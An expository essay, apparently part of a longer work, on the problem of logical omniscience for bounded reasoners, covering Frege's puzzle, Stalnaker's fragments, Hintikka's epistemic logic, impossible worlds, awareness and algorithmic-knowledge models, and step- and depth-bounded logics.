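A reasoner that accepts only equalities can thus treat all underivable equalities as false at once without contradiction. This does not hold for sentences in general. For example, "a = b or a = c" implies neither a = b nor a = c, but a model that made both false would also make the original sentence false. The completeness proof for first-order logic sketched in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses a method due to Leon Henkin, therefore needs an additional step. It goes through all the sentences of the language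 and adds each one that is consistent with those already accepted. It builds a model out of constants only after this step has settled every sentence.

A person who accepts a set of axioms can leave one of its theorems open without inconsistency, but cannot consistently deny it. A sentence follows from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in every model of those axioms. Cole's equality follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who accepts the axioms and denies the equality has beliefs that are not all true in any model. By completeness, a contradiction can be derived from those beliefs in finitely many steps.

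That derivation may be too long to find. An example is Gödel's sentence about the length of its own proofs. Arithmetic can prove this sentence, but if arithmetic is consistent, every proof has at least 10^100 symbols. The sentence's negation contradicts the axioms, but a derivation of the contradiction needs only a few extra lines to become a proof of the sentence, so it must also have nearly 10^100 symbols. A reasoner could believe the negation for as long as the universe lasts without finding the contradiction.

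Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, names these two conditions. A person's beliefs are *incomplete* if she fails to endorse something that follows from what she endorses, and *incoherent* if she denies it. (Parikh's "incoherent" applies to the sentences a person accepts or denies, so it differs from the usual sense in probability theory.) As an example of incoherence, he cites a question from the psychologist Shane Frederick, who asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Half of the Princeton students (47 of 93) and 56% of the Michigan students (164 of 293) answered incorrectly. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but one addition shows the contradiction, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

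Incomplete reasoning also limits the harm from incoherent beliefs. Parikh imagines someone who believes that all men are equal and that Gandhi and Hitler are both men, but denies that Gandhi and Hitler are equal. By the principle of explosion, these beliefs entail that pigs fly, but hardly anyone who held them would draw that conclusion.

### The two equalities for f

The function f from the congruence closure trace illustrates this with small models. Suppose the reasoner accepts only f³(a) = a. The term model then has three objects, the classes of a, f(a) and f²(a), and f takes each object to the next and the last back to the first. In this model f(a) ≠ a, so the reasoner can add f(a) ≠ a without contradiction. It could instead add f(a) = a, because a model with a single object makes every equality true. So f(a) = a is independent of f³(a) = a.

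Suppose the equality f⁵(a) = a is added to f³(a) = a. It is false in the three-object cycle, where five steps from a lead to f²(a). In any model of both equalities, a lies on a cycle of f whose length divides both 3 and 5. The only such length is 1, so f(a) = a. No model makes both equalities and f(a) ≠ a true, so a reasoner that accepts all three is inconsistent whether or not it has noticed.

Just before the last merge of the trace, the program held two classes, {a, f²(a), f³(a), f⁵(a)} and {f(a), f⁴(a)}. Suppose these are the two objects of a model, P and Q. Since a is in P and f(a) is in Q, f must take P to Q. But f²(a) and f³(a) are both in P, so f must also take P to P, and no function can do both. The term model avoids this problem because it uses every equality that the axioms prove, whereas the program had not yet applied congruence everywhere.

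The seven equalities the program held at that moment are still consistent, since the one-object model makes them true. The inconsistency comes entirely from treating the eight missing equalities as false.

### Frege's puzzle

Mathematicians routinely replace equals by equals. If 2^67 − 1 is odd, so is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, because they are the same number. The same replacement goes wrong in a report of what someone believes. Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, but it seems absurd to conclude that he believed 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 is prime, since a product of two integers greater than 1 is obviously not prime.

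Gottlob Frege raised this problem in 1892. *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates* (Sassarini, 2025) separates it into a puzzle about identity statements and one about belief reports. "Hesperus" names Venus as seen in the evening, and "Phosphorus" names Venus as seen in the morning. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" reports an astronomical discovery. If a name contributed only its object to a sentence, the two sentences would give the same information. The puzzle about belief reports arises because Jane may say that Hesperus is visible in the evening without ever having heard the name "Phosphorus". It then seems true that she believes Hesperus is visible in the evening and false that she believes Phosphorus is visible in the evening.

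Both puzzles challenge *compositionality*, the principle that a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The puzzles remain when meanings are described using possible worlds. If Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet in every possible world, "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" are true in the same worlds. The problem is worse in arithmetic, because on the standard view every truth of arithmetic is true in all possible worlds.

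Quotation is the one context where nobody expects substitution to work. "Hesperus" has eight letters and "Phosphorus" has ten, although both names refer to the same planet. Several answers to Frege's puzzle depend on how closely belief reports resemble quotation.

### A program that believes Fermat's Last Theorem

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes what can happen when a programmer overlooks this in *The Quotation is Not the Referent*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Suppose a program may always substitute equal terms, and it treats every true statement as equal to "true". Both 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem are then equal to "true", so from "I believe 2 + 2 = 4" the program can derive "I believe true", and from that "I believe Fermat's Last Theorem". The theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater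 than 2, went unproved for more than three centuries until Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995.

Congruence closure would produce the same error. Programs such as Sundance put every statement they accept into the class of "true". Suppose a programmer adds a function B, where B(p) means that Mary believes p, and enters the fact that Mary believes 2 + 2 = 4. If the program has also accepted Fermat's Last Theorem, both statements are in the same class, so congruence makes B of one equal to B of the other, and the program concludes that Mary believes the theorem. It would also conclude that she believes every other statement it accepts and, if she believed one statement it had refuted, that she believes every statement it has refuted.

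Yudkowsky compares the mistake to subtracting 5 grams from 20 metres. An expression is a different type of thing from the planet or number it refers to, and a belief needs the expression as its input. The expressions "2 + 2" and "4" are different even though they refer to the same number. He suggests writing quoted words in a visibly different code, such as a number for each letter, so that programmers cannot confuse an expression with what it refers to. In a congruence closure program, this amounts to storing each quoted sentence as a constant with no subterms. Merging 2 + 2 with 4 then has no effect on the sentence Mary believes.

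This repairs the program, but it also blocks some inferences people want. If Mary believes the sentence "Jack and Jill are here", we can't infer whether she believes the sentence "Jill and Jack are here". A French speaker and an English speaker who both believe that 2 + 2 = 4 seem to agree about something, although they would use different sentences to say it.

### What a mathematical belief is about

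Frege's own answer was that a word has a reference and also a *sense*, which is a way of presenting the object it refers to. "Hesperus" presents Venus as the evening star and "Phosphorus" presents it as the morning star. Frege held that words inside a belief report refer to their usual senses, so Jane's two reports concern different thoughts. He also held that a complete sentence refers to its truth value, which is what the faulty program supplied to "believes". On his theory, the programmer should have supplied the thought. Likewise, "2^67 − 1" and Cole's product would present one number in two ways, and Mersenne could have had a belief about it under one presentation and not the other.

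Timothy Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, argues that differences in sense cannot explain all such cases. "Furze" and "gorse" are two English words for the same shrub, with the same meaning. He imagines Penny, who learned "furze" from flowering plants and "gorse" from plants without flowers, and does not realise that they are the same kind. People want to say that she believes that furze has yellow flowers but does not believe that gorse does.

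A Fregean can reply that the words have different private senses for Penny. Williamson then describes Pat, who recognises furze and gorse in exactly the same way but slightly worries that they might be different kinds. For her, only the words differ. If that is enough for a difference in sense, senses add nothing to the words. Arithmetic raises the same problem, because a reasoner short of time can fail to see almost any equality, and senses that account for every such failure would have to be nearly as numerous as the expressions.

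The philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses a much coarser notion of a proposition, as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. All truths of mathematics are then a single proposition, the set of all worlds, and everybody believes it. On this account, people who fail to recognize a mathematical truth lack knowledge about language. A mathematician in 1890 did not know that the string of symbols "2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287" expresses this proposition. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, quote Stalnaker's description of such ignorance as "the failure to see what propositions are expressed by the expressions in question".

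Some critics doubt that the ignorance is about language. Mark Jago objects that a chess player who overlooks a winning strategy does not seem to have misunderstood any words. Hartry Field points out that people who believe different impossible things act differently. Someone who thinks she can trisect a 60-degree angle with a ruler and compass reaches for the compass, while someone who thinks a certain map needs more than four colours reaches for coloured pencils. Field finds it hard to explain this difference by different attitudes to sentences.

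Stalnaker saw another difficulty with his own account. Suppose someone knows that each axiom of a system expresses a truth, and that the rules lead from true sentences to true sentences. These facts about language together imply that every theorem expresses a truth. If possible worlds represent her knowledge, she knows everything that follows from what she knows, so she knows that each theorem expresses a truth. The account therefore still implies logical omniscience, but about language instead of mathematics.

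His remedy was to divide the mind into *fragments*, each with its own set of possible worlds. A person knows everything that follows from one fragment, but she may never combine the contents of two. David Lewis reported that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo link fragments to tasks. A person who can spell "dreamt" in an essay may still fail to complete a crossword entry that ends in MT.

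Bjerring and Tang object that each fragment remains logically omniscient. If one fragment contains some premises and the rules needed for a proof, it also contains the conclusion, however long the proof is. For example, a student might read "f³(a) = a" and "f⁵(a) = a" on the same line, understand both, and know the rules of equality. If she keeps this information in one fragment, she counts as knowing that f(a) = a before she has done any work.

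To avoid this result, Stalnaker's defenders could say that the premises and the rules are in separate fragments even here. Bjerring and Tang reply that such extreme division leaves no reason to expect people to draw the easy conclusions they usually draw. The defenders could also say that the student knows a rule in general but does not recognise an instance of it. Bjerring and Tang ask what would prevent her from recognising it, given that she understands the premises.

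Their question is compelling when the conclusion is one step away. In a long proof, the natural answer is that she has not reached that step yet. But a set of possible worlds cannot represent this answer, because it does not record steps. A conclusion one line away and one a million lines away are both true in every world where the premises are true.

Parikh restores the steps of deduction by making sentences the objects of belief, at least for people who have language. At any moment a person has a finite stock of sentences she believes. When a decision depends on some sentence, she first looks for it or its negation in her stock. If neither is there, she tries to derive one with the resources she currently has. Deduction changes the stock without new information from outside, and the same stock can lead to different deductions on different occasions.

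One of his examples is Lois Lane, who does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. She plans to ask Clark Kent about dinner when she sees him. When Superman appears on her balcony, she does not ask, because her stock of sentences does not include "I am seeing Clark Kent". Word order causes less trouble for her than for the program with quoted sentences. If she plans to invite Jack and Jill and instead notes that Jill and Jack are in front of her, she can derive the sentence she needs in a few steps.

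Parikh argues that we cannot get objects of belief between sentences and sets of worlds by grouping only the sentences that people easily see to be equivalent. People may easily see that each sentence in a chain is equivalent to the next, yet find it very hard to see that the first is equivalent to the last. If easy equivalence put two sentences in the same group, the whole chain would be in one group, and anyone who believed the first sentence would also believe the last. What counts as easy also varies between people, since a chess champion may see twenty moves ahead in an endgame and a beginner cannot.

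Parikh gives a different account of belief for animals and young children, identifying their beliefs with what must be true for their plans to work. A dog digging for a bone, for example, believes there is a bone below. Within a single plan, these beliefs include all their logical consequences. Parikh remarks that it is odd for creatures without language to be logically omniscient in this respect.

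Sentences have disadvantages as objects of human belief too. Williamson points out that "How many people know that gorse has yellow flowers?" is not a question about an English sentence, because a botanist who speaks no English may know this. Likewise, two mathematicians who have proved Cole's equality in different notations have proved the same thing.

Williamson suspects that the mistake lies in the judgements that give rise to the puzzle. We usually find out what people believe by observing which sentences they accept. In 1979 Saul Kripke stated the principle that normal speakers of English who think a sentence over and sincerely accept it believe what it states. Williamson regards this method as quick but fallible, like judging the shapes of objects by their colour boundaries, which camouflage exploits. The method can give different answers for different sentences even when they express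 the same proposition. Theories of belief that reproduce all our judgements about such cases may therefore be fitting errors in the data.

Williamson prefers to identify propositions with sets of worlds, and he accepts the consequences, including that, strictly speaking, anyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 knows Fermat's Last Theorem. Sassarini describes a less radical option, on which a belief report is true only if the person believes the proposition under a presentation that matters in the conversation. Williamson considers this adjustment ad hoc. He also argues against the view that propositions are built up from objects and properties as sentences are from words. On that view, each property of propositions would correspond to at least one proposition. But there are more properties of propositions than propositions, because any set has more subsets than members.

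Williamson still has to explain why Fermat's Last Theorem needed a proof. He says that people have attitudes to a proposition under different *guises*, and that sentences serve well enough as guises in mathematics. A theory of bounded reasoners that follows him must therefore keep track of sentences, as Parikh's does. Keeping track of sentences is hard to avoid when beliefs come in degrees. One can say that a person believes a proposition if she believes it under at least one guise. But if she is certain of "2 + 2 = 4" and gives some unproved theorem a credence of 1/2, the same rule would assign two different credences to the one proposition that both sentences express.

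### Two records and one patient

Doubt about an equality can resemble more ordinary doubts, such as whether two medical records belong to the same patient or whether two citations refer to the same paper. *Existence and Identity Uncertainty*, a textbook section on probabilistic models, defines identity uncertainty as uncertainty about whether two symbols denote the same entity.

Each possible answer sorts the records into groups, one for each patient. There are 203 ways to sort six records and 115,975 ways to sort ten, and the number grows faster than any exponential. Programs cannot check them all, so they commonly start from one arrangement and move records between groups at random, visiting likelier arrangements more often.

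A clinic can group six records by patient in 203 ways, all of them logically possible, and it needs further facts about the world, such as dates of birth or fingerprints, to choose between them. The six terms from a to f⁵(a) can also be grouped in 203 ways, but only two are possible for a function with f³(a) = a: three classes of two terms, or one class of six. Once the reasoner also accepts f⁵(a) = a, only the class of six remains.

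A reasoner that holds both equalities but has not yet derived f(a) = a therefore needs no further facts to derive it. A clinic can represent its doubt by assigning a probability to each possible arrangement of its records. If the reasoner did the same for its doubt about f(a) = a, it would have to assign nonzero probability to an arrangement that no function satisfying both equalities can produce.

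## Logics for agents that do not know all consequences

The standard logic of knowledge cannot describe a reasoner that accepts f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a but has not derived f(a) = a, so logicians have modified it in several ways. It is easy to describe an agent that misses hard consequences, but much harder to ensure that the agent still draws all the easy ones.

### Hintikka's definition

In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built a logic in which an agent knows a sentence if and only if it is true in every world she considers possible. He defined belief the same way. A "world" can be small, as long as it settles whether each sentence of the language is true. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* quotes Hintikka's complaint that calling such scenarios possible worlds is a symptom of "intellectual megalomania".

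Under this definition, an agent learns by ruling worlds out. Jago (2006), in *Imagine the Possibilities*, gives a simple case. Someone who knows only "p or q" considers three kinds of world possible: those where both are true, those where only p is, and those where only q is. If she then learns that p is false, only the last kind remains, so she knows q. Nothing in the model corresponds to inferring q. That seems harmless when the inference is so short, but the same thing happens with inferences of any length:

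1. Suppose an agent knows A, and B follows from A.
2. By the definition, A is true in every world she considers possible.
3. Since B follows from A, B is true in every possible world where A is true.
4. So B is true in every world she considers possible, and she knows B.

The argument also works with many premises. For example, f(a) = a holds in every possible world where f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a both hold, so the argument implies that an agent who knows those two equalities also knows that f(a) = a. With no premises, it implies that an agent knows every truth of logic.

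Jago points out that, on this account, nobody could learn anything from a consequence of what they already knew. He contrasts this with how people behave. In 1986 a friend told Andrew Wiles that Ken Ribet had proved a link between Fermat's Last Theorem and another conjecture, and Wiles recalls knowing at once that his life was changing course. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell Gottlob Frege that his axioms for arithmetic led to a contradiction, and Frege began to doubt principles he had worked on for years. Engineers run programs that search a design for states it should never enter, although the design already determines what the search will find.

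The account causes similar trouble for ignorance. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) considers closure of ignorance under logical equivalence, the principle that anyone ignorant of a statement is also ignorant of every statement logically equivalent to it. All tautologies are equivalent, so under this principle a student who cannot tell that some complicated formula is a tautology would also be ignorant of "it is raining or it is not".

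Jago restates Hintikka's own diagnosis, from 1975, as four claims that cannot all be true. Put in terms of knowledge, they are:

- An agent knows a sentence exactly when it is true in every world she considers possible.
- Some agents know a sentence without knowing everything that follows from it.
- A sentence is logically true exactly when it is true in every logically possible world.
- Every world an agent considers possible is logically possible.

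Hintikka rejected the last claim. Others have kept it and changed the first.

### Lists, awareness and algorithms

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four ways to avoid logical omniscience. The simplest attaches to each world a list of the sentences the agent knows there. If an agent knows f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a but not f(a) = a, her list contains the first two equations but not the third. The list need not be closed under any rule of inference, even the step from "A and B" to A. But whoever builds the model must already know what the agent knows, so the model does not explain her knowledge.

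Kurt Konolige improved on this in 1986 by generating the list from a few initial sentences, adding whatever follows by a fixed set of sound but possibly incomplete rules. An agent with rules for reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity but not congruence, for instance, would derive f³(a) = f⁵(a) but could never reach f(a) = a. This describes a reasoner who lacks a rule, but one who has all the rules and has run out of time needs a different treatment.

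In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added *awareness* to Hintikka's condition, so that an agent knows a sentence only if she is also aware of it. In the example, f(a) = a is true in every world she considers possible, but she does not know it because she is not aware of it.

How well this works depends on what awareness is. Economists usually assume that an agent is unaware of certain basic concepts, and therefore of exactly the sentences that involve them. This describes someone who has never heard of prime numbers, but it doesn't explain how the agent in the example could fail to know that f(a) = a. If she is aware of f³(a) = a, she is aware of f, a and the equals sign, so she is also aware of f(a) = a and therefore knows it. To prevent this, the modeller has to decide sentence by sentence what she is aware of, which is little better than listing the sentences she knows.

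*Algorithmic knowledge*, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced in 1994, replaces Hintikka's condition with a program. The program takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and the agent knows the sentences that get a "yes". The program is *sound* if it returns "yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "no" only for sentences that are false in at least one of them. Congruence closure with a limit on the number of merges is a program of this kind. It returns "?" for f(a) = a when the limit is four merges and "yes" when it is five.

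Halpern and Pucella apply the idea to security. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described a standard eavesdropper, who can take messages apart and decrypt them if he has the key, but cannot break a code. A program that uses these rules to search for ways to extract a message precisely describes what the eavesdropper knows.

The method needs a particular program, though, and often none is available. Someone who wonders whether an eavesdropper has read her message may not know or care how he works. The method also changes what knowledge claims mean, since "she knows that n is prime" becomes "this program confirms that n is prime".

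### Impossible worlds

Hintikka's own solution was to let agents consider *impossible worlds*, which look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. Veikko Rantala later gave the idea a formal semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists four competing definitions of the term, and the relevant one here is a world where the laws of logic fail. In Halpern and Pucella's version, each impossible world has a list of sentences, and a sentence is true there if it is on the list. An agent who has not derived f(a) = a considers possible a world whose list contains f³(a) = a, f⁵(a) = a and f(a) ≠ a.

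Halpern and Pucella think the impossible-worlds approach best describes someone who does not know whether a number n is prime. She should consider two worlds possible, one where n is prime and one where it is composite, even though one of them is logically impossible. An awareness model can use a single world, where n has its actual status and she is unaware of it, but this omits the fact that she considers both answers possible.

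They also suggest choosing the worlds by starting with every combination of answers to the questions the agent cares about, then discarding those that fail some quick test. The test might rule out a world where 3 is composite but keep one where the prime 2^24,036,583 − 1 is composite. For the six undecided numbers in Archibald's survey of 2^p − 1, the method gives 2⁶ = 64 worlds, of which 63 are impossible. Settling whether one of the numbers is prime rules out half of the 64 worlds, so computation narrows the set as observation does in Hintikka's original model.

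Without such a test, it is unclear which impossible worlds to admit. If any set of sentences counts as a world, an agent can believe "A and B" without believing A. Some logicians require impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, such as a *paraconsistent* one, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Bjerring and Skipper object in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that this makes the agent omniscient about the weaker logic. The requirement also misdescribes a computer that generates classical proofs one after another, since the computer uses classical logic and misses consequences because it has not yet generated their proofs.

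Allowing impossible worlds can also create propositions, understood as sets of worlds, that no sentence expresses. With ten unrelated basic sentences there are 1,024 possible worlds, and every set of these worlds is the set where some compound sentence is true. If instead every selection from any ten sentences counts as a world, there are again 1,024 worlds, but only ten of the 2^1024 sets of worlds correspond to a sentence on the list. Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, argues that, under weak assumptions, no sentence expresses most of the propositions built from possible and impossible worlds.

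### What the four approaches can express

Earlier logicians had proved, and Halpern and Pucella restate, that for any finite list of sentences and any consistent description of the world, each of the four approaches has a model where the description is true and the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. The four approaches therefore impose no laws on knowledge, and the only principles that hold in all their models are those of ordinary propositional logic.

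The proof for awareness relies on a trick, a model in which the agent considers no world possible. Every sentence, even a contradiction, is then trivially true in every world she considers possible, so her awareness alone determines what she knows. The proof for impossible worlds gives her a single impossible world whose list of true sentences is the required one.

Halpern and Pucella show that the approaches are no longer equivalent if every agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world. With awareness or impossible worlds, everything an agent knows is then true in that world, so she cannot know both A and "not A". She can still know both if her knowledge is defined by a list or an algorithm, because those definitions don't depend on which worlds she considers possible.

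Awareness models and impossible-worlds models also differ in whether an agent can know "I know A" without knowing A. She can in awareness models, because her awareness can vary from world to world, but not in impossible-worlds models. This difference disappears if the actual world is always among those she considers possible, and both approaches then have just one law of knowledge, that whatever an agent knows is true. The approaches differ again when probabilities are added, because only the awareness approach keeps all the probability axioms.

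### How obvious steps bring omniscience back

These models can represent an agent who misses a theorem with a thousand-page proof, but they also allow her to miss every other consequence of her beliefs. Bjerring and Skipper describe someone who sees heavy snow outside and believes that she should wear a winter jacket if it snows heavily. She will normally put one on, and to explain why, we have to assume that she can infer that she should.

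The philosopher David Lewis described the distinction that seems to be missing here in a letter to Graham Priest. He said he could reason about *subtly* impossible situations, but rejected a supposition once it led to a *blatantly* impossible one. He added that he did not understand the difference. A natural proposal is to admit subtly impossible worlds and exclude blatantly impossible ones.

Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* precisely defines the difference between blatant and subtle inconsistency for propositional logic. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if it contains a sentence and its negation, or would after one application of a rule. Any other inconsistent set is subtly inconsistent. The sentences A, "if A then B" and "not B" are blatantly inconsistent, because B follows in one step. The sentences A, B, "if A then, if B then C" and "not C" are subtly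 inconsistent, because it takes two steps to reach C.

He then proves that the proposal fails. Suppose that, for each sentence, every world contains either that sentence or its negation. If no world is blatantly inconsistent, then no world is inconsistent at all.

The reason is that a world must contain either the sentence or its negation for every line of a proof. If it contains A and "if A then B", it must also contain B, because otherwise it would contain "not B" and a contradiction would follow in one step. If it contains the negation of "if A then B", it must contain A and "not B", since Bjerring counts deriving these two as one step. Its sentences therefore follow the truth tables for "if" and "not", which are enough to define the other connectives of propositional logic. Some assignment of truth values then makes all its sentences true together, so the world is consistent.

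The same thing happens with f. Starting from f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a, each line below takes one step (treating symmetry as free):

1. f⁴(a) = f(a), applying f to both sides of the first equality
2. f⁵(a) = f²(a), applying f to both sides of line 1
3. f²(a) = a, from line 2 and the second equality
4. f³(a) = f(a), applying f to both sides of line 3
5. f(a) = a, from line 4 and the first equality

If the two equalities and f(a) ≠ a are all true at a world, then line 5 is false there, so some line must be the first false one. Everything that line follows from is true at the world, so the world contains a contradiction that takes only one step to derive, even though the inconsistency looks subtle when we consider only the original three sentences.

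Bjerring and Skipper show that leaving some sentences unsettled does not help. If a world must contain every obvious consequence of what it contains, then a world with the two equalities must also contain line 1, therefore line 2, and so on to line 5. The same argument applies without worlds to anyone who believes every obvious consequence of her beliefs. Counting anything provable within ten steps as "obvious" changes nothing, because a longer proof can still be divided into obvious parts. Parikh's argument about chains of sentences, each easily seen to be equivalent to the next, has the same form.

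In an earlier thesis, *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, Bjerring (2010) examined several constructions intended to avoid both extremes and found none that worked. Every agent who is not omniscient must therefore miss at least one obvious consequence of something she believes. Rasmussen concludes more generally that a bounded agent's knowledge satisfies no closure principle except the trivial one that she knows what she knows. The open question is how such an agent can still count as competent.

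### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Skipper answer that competence is an ability to extend one's beliefs, so a model should not represent it as a feature of the beliefs themselves. Someone who has not thought about line 1 does not yet believe it, but can answer "yes" as soon as somebody asks.

One logic counts any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences as an impossible world and adds an operator ⟨n⟩, read as "after some n steps of reasoning". By reasoning, an agent can replace each impossible world she considers with one that contains the same sentences and also some that follow from them within n steps. She believes q after some n steps if she can choose the replacements so that q is true in every world she then considers.

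Their main theorem is that if q follows from k premises within n steps, and the agent can come to believe those premises after m₁, ..., m_k steps, then she can come to believe q after n + m₁ + ... + m_k steps. For example, if she can reach A in one step and "if A then B" in two, and inferring B from them takes one more, she can reach B in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

An agent who starts with the two equalities for f can derive f(a) = a in five steps. If she is limited to four, she cannot derive it, assuming she has no other relevant beliefs and no rule that gives a shorter route. Either way, she need not believe it at the start. The collapse argument no longer applies, because each further obvious step counts toward her limit.

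This reconciles competence with ignorance, but it can overstate what people can do. The operator requires only that some chain of n steps leads to q, and an agent may not know which chain. For example, multiplying Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1 takes few steps, but the operator does not reflect how hard the factors were to find. Bjerring and Skipper also define an operator for what an agent believes after *any* n steps, but it adds no new beliefs, since an agent can use those steps to derive what she already believes. Predicting what an agent will conclude requires an account of which steps she tries, which leads back to algorithmic knowledge.

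Inference steps also differ in difficulty. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* mentions an experiment with four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. The visible sides are 3, 8, red and brown, and the subject must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an even number on one side, the other side is red". The answer is 8 and brown. Most people miss the brown card in puzzles of this form, although it takes only one step to infer that a card that is not red should not have an even number. Some logics therefore specify how much time or memory each inference rule uses.

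Mai (2024) adds operators for "realizing" a consequence to a logic with impossible states, to avoid both omniscience and complete logical incompetence. The logics in *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) distinguish what an agent could observe in principle from what she can observe with a given budget of time, memory or energy. However, they represent a piece of evidence as a set of possible states, so evidence that establishes a sentence also establishes everything that follows from it. The budget therefore limits observation but not deduction.

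### Limiting suppositions and measuring proofs

*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) describes the *depth-bounded* logics of Marcello D'Agostino and his colleagues, which limit how many suppositions an agent may nest inside one another. Only steps that require her to suppose something she does not know count toward the limit. For example, an agent might know "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C". To reach C, she supposes that A is true and gets C, then supposes that A is false and gets B, and so C again. At depth 0 she can use only information she has, so she cannot derive C, but at depth 1 she can. With no limit on depth, the result is classical logic.

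A chain of a million conclusions, each following directly from earlier ones, has depth 0, so an agent limited to depth 0 believes the last line as soon as she believes the premises. In effect, D'Agostino accepts the collapse argument and chooses which steps count as obvious so that closure under them is tractable. For each fixed depth, under suitable restrictions on what the agent may suppose, a program can check in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows. This describes a fast computer working on short problems reasonably well, but it fits a person with pencil and paper less well, because she gets tired on long chains even when they contain no suppositions.

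*Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (2023) uses "depth" differently, to mean how deeply "knows" is nested, as in "Ann knows that Bob knows that it is raining". It limits how many levels of nesting an agent can follow, and works out how many levels children need to solve a classic puzzle in which they deduce from each other's silence whether their own foreheads are muddy. The limit has no effect on arithmetic such as Cole's equality, which does not contain "knows".

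In *Logical omniscience as a computational complexity problem*, Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets propose a test for a logic as a whole. They call an agent non-omniscient if, whenever her logic proves that she knows F, one can find a proof of F in time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the claim "she knows F". Hintikka's logic fails this test because that claim is barely longer than F and, on a standard assumption in complexity theory, some tautologies have no proof of comparable length.

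*Justification logics* pass the test. They replace "she knows F" with "t is a justification for F", where t is a term that records how the evidence leads to F. If F is hard to prove, t is long, and the claim is long too because it contains t. A claim to know that 2^67 − 1 is composite would have to include something like Cole's factors, which make the proof easy to find. The explanation that a proof forest produces for f(a) = a plays much the same role as t.

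In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2014) trace the problem to chains of simple steps, as Bjerring does, and conclude that a solution has to be quantitative. However, their test does not identify which justifications an agent has found, so a logic that passes can still attribute to her a justification that would take a lifetime to read.

### Treating "obvious" as vague

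Jago accepts that every non-omniscient agent misses some obvious consequence, and calls each such case an *epistemic oversight*. He finds particular cases bizarre, because a rational agent who believes the premises of an obvious inference ought to believe its conclusion. He proposes that oversights exist but nobody can ever identify one, since it is never determinate that an agent fails to know a trivial consequence of what she knows.

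The idea resembles a common treatment of vague words. Removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap, but no particular grain seems to make the difference. Likewise, a student may know the first line of a long proof but not the last, and there may be no fact about exactly where her knowledge ends. Jago holds that it is never rational to assert something indeterminate, so nobody can rationally accuse the student of missing a particular obvious step.

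Bjerring and Skipper agree that oversights are unavoidable but reject this way of protecting the agent's competence. Computer programs are clear counterexamples if what a program has stored counts as what it knows. Just before the last merge in the congruence closure trace, the program lacks exactly one obvious next step, and a user can identify it.

With people, too, we can often say how far someone has got in a proof. If a phone call interrupts a student after line 3, she has not reached line 4, and nobody would call her irrational for that. Jago's appeal to vagueness is plausible as an account of which inferences are obvious to a given person. But an oversight looks bizarre only if a competent reasoner must already have drawn every obvious conclusion, and the collapse argument shows that no bounded reasoner can have done so.

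### Omniscience as an ideal

Many philosophers accept that nobody is logically omniscient but still think beliefs ought to meet that standard. Frege's reaction to Russell's letter of June 1902 supports them. He treated the contradiction in the letter as a fault his axioms had always had, which makes sense only if a set of beliefs should be judged by all its consequences, including those nobody has drawn.

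This standard for beliefs need not apply to the people who hold them. Frege, for example, was not careless, though his axioms were inconsistent. In a 2009 passage that Bjerring quotes, Jago calls a coherent and deductively closed set of beliefs "an ideal of rational enquiry", but says an agent can be rational without reaching it if it reasons as well as its resources allow. Paul Weirich takes a similar position in a 2004 book, arguing that agents with limited minds can fully meet every standard that applies to agents with those limits.

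Others doubt that omniscience is a useful ideal even for beliefs. Robert Stalnaker observed that an omniscient agent would have no reason to think about what she already knows. Scott Aaronson repeats the point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) and notes that such thinking is the main activity of philosophy. An ideal agent is therefore a poor guide to which questions are worth thinking about. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people should not try to believe all the consequences of their beliefs, because most are trivial and would only clutter the mind.

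Drawing more consequences, as the ideal requires, can also make a reasoner worse off. Herbie, for example, is useful partly because it usually stops before it derives 0 = 1 from its rules. Most people probably have some inconsistent beliefs too, and would believe everything if they drew every consequence of them. Even if the ideal also requires consistency, a reasoner who cannot find her inconsistencies cannot remove them before she starts drawing more consequences.

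David Makinson's *preface paradox* (1965) raises a difficulty for closure under logical consequence that more time to reason would not remove. A careful historian believes each of the thousand claims in her book. She also believes that at least one of them is false, since every long book she has checked contained a mistake. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but closure would require her to believe that all thousand claims are true, which contradicts her belief that at least one is false. Some defenders of closure reply that it applies only to what she is certain of, and that she should give each claim a high credence instead of believing it outright. Probability theory would then have to supply the standard for her less than certain beliefs.

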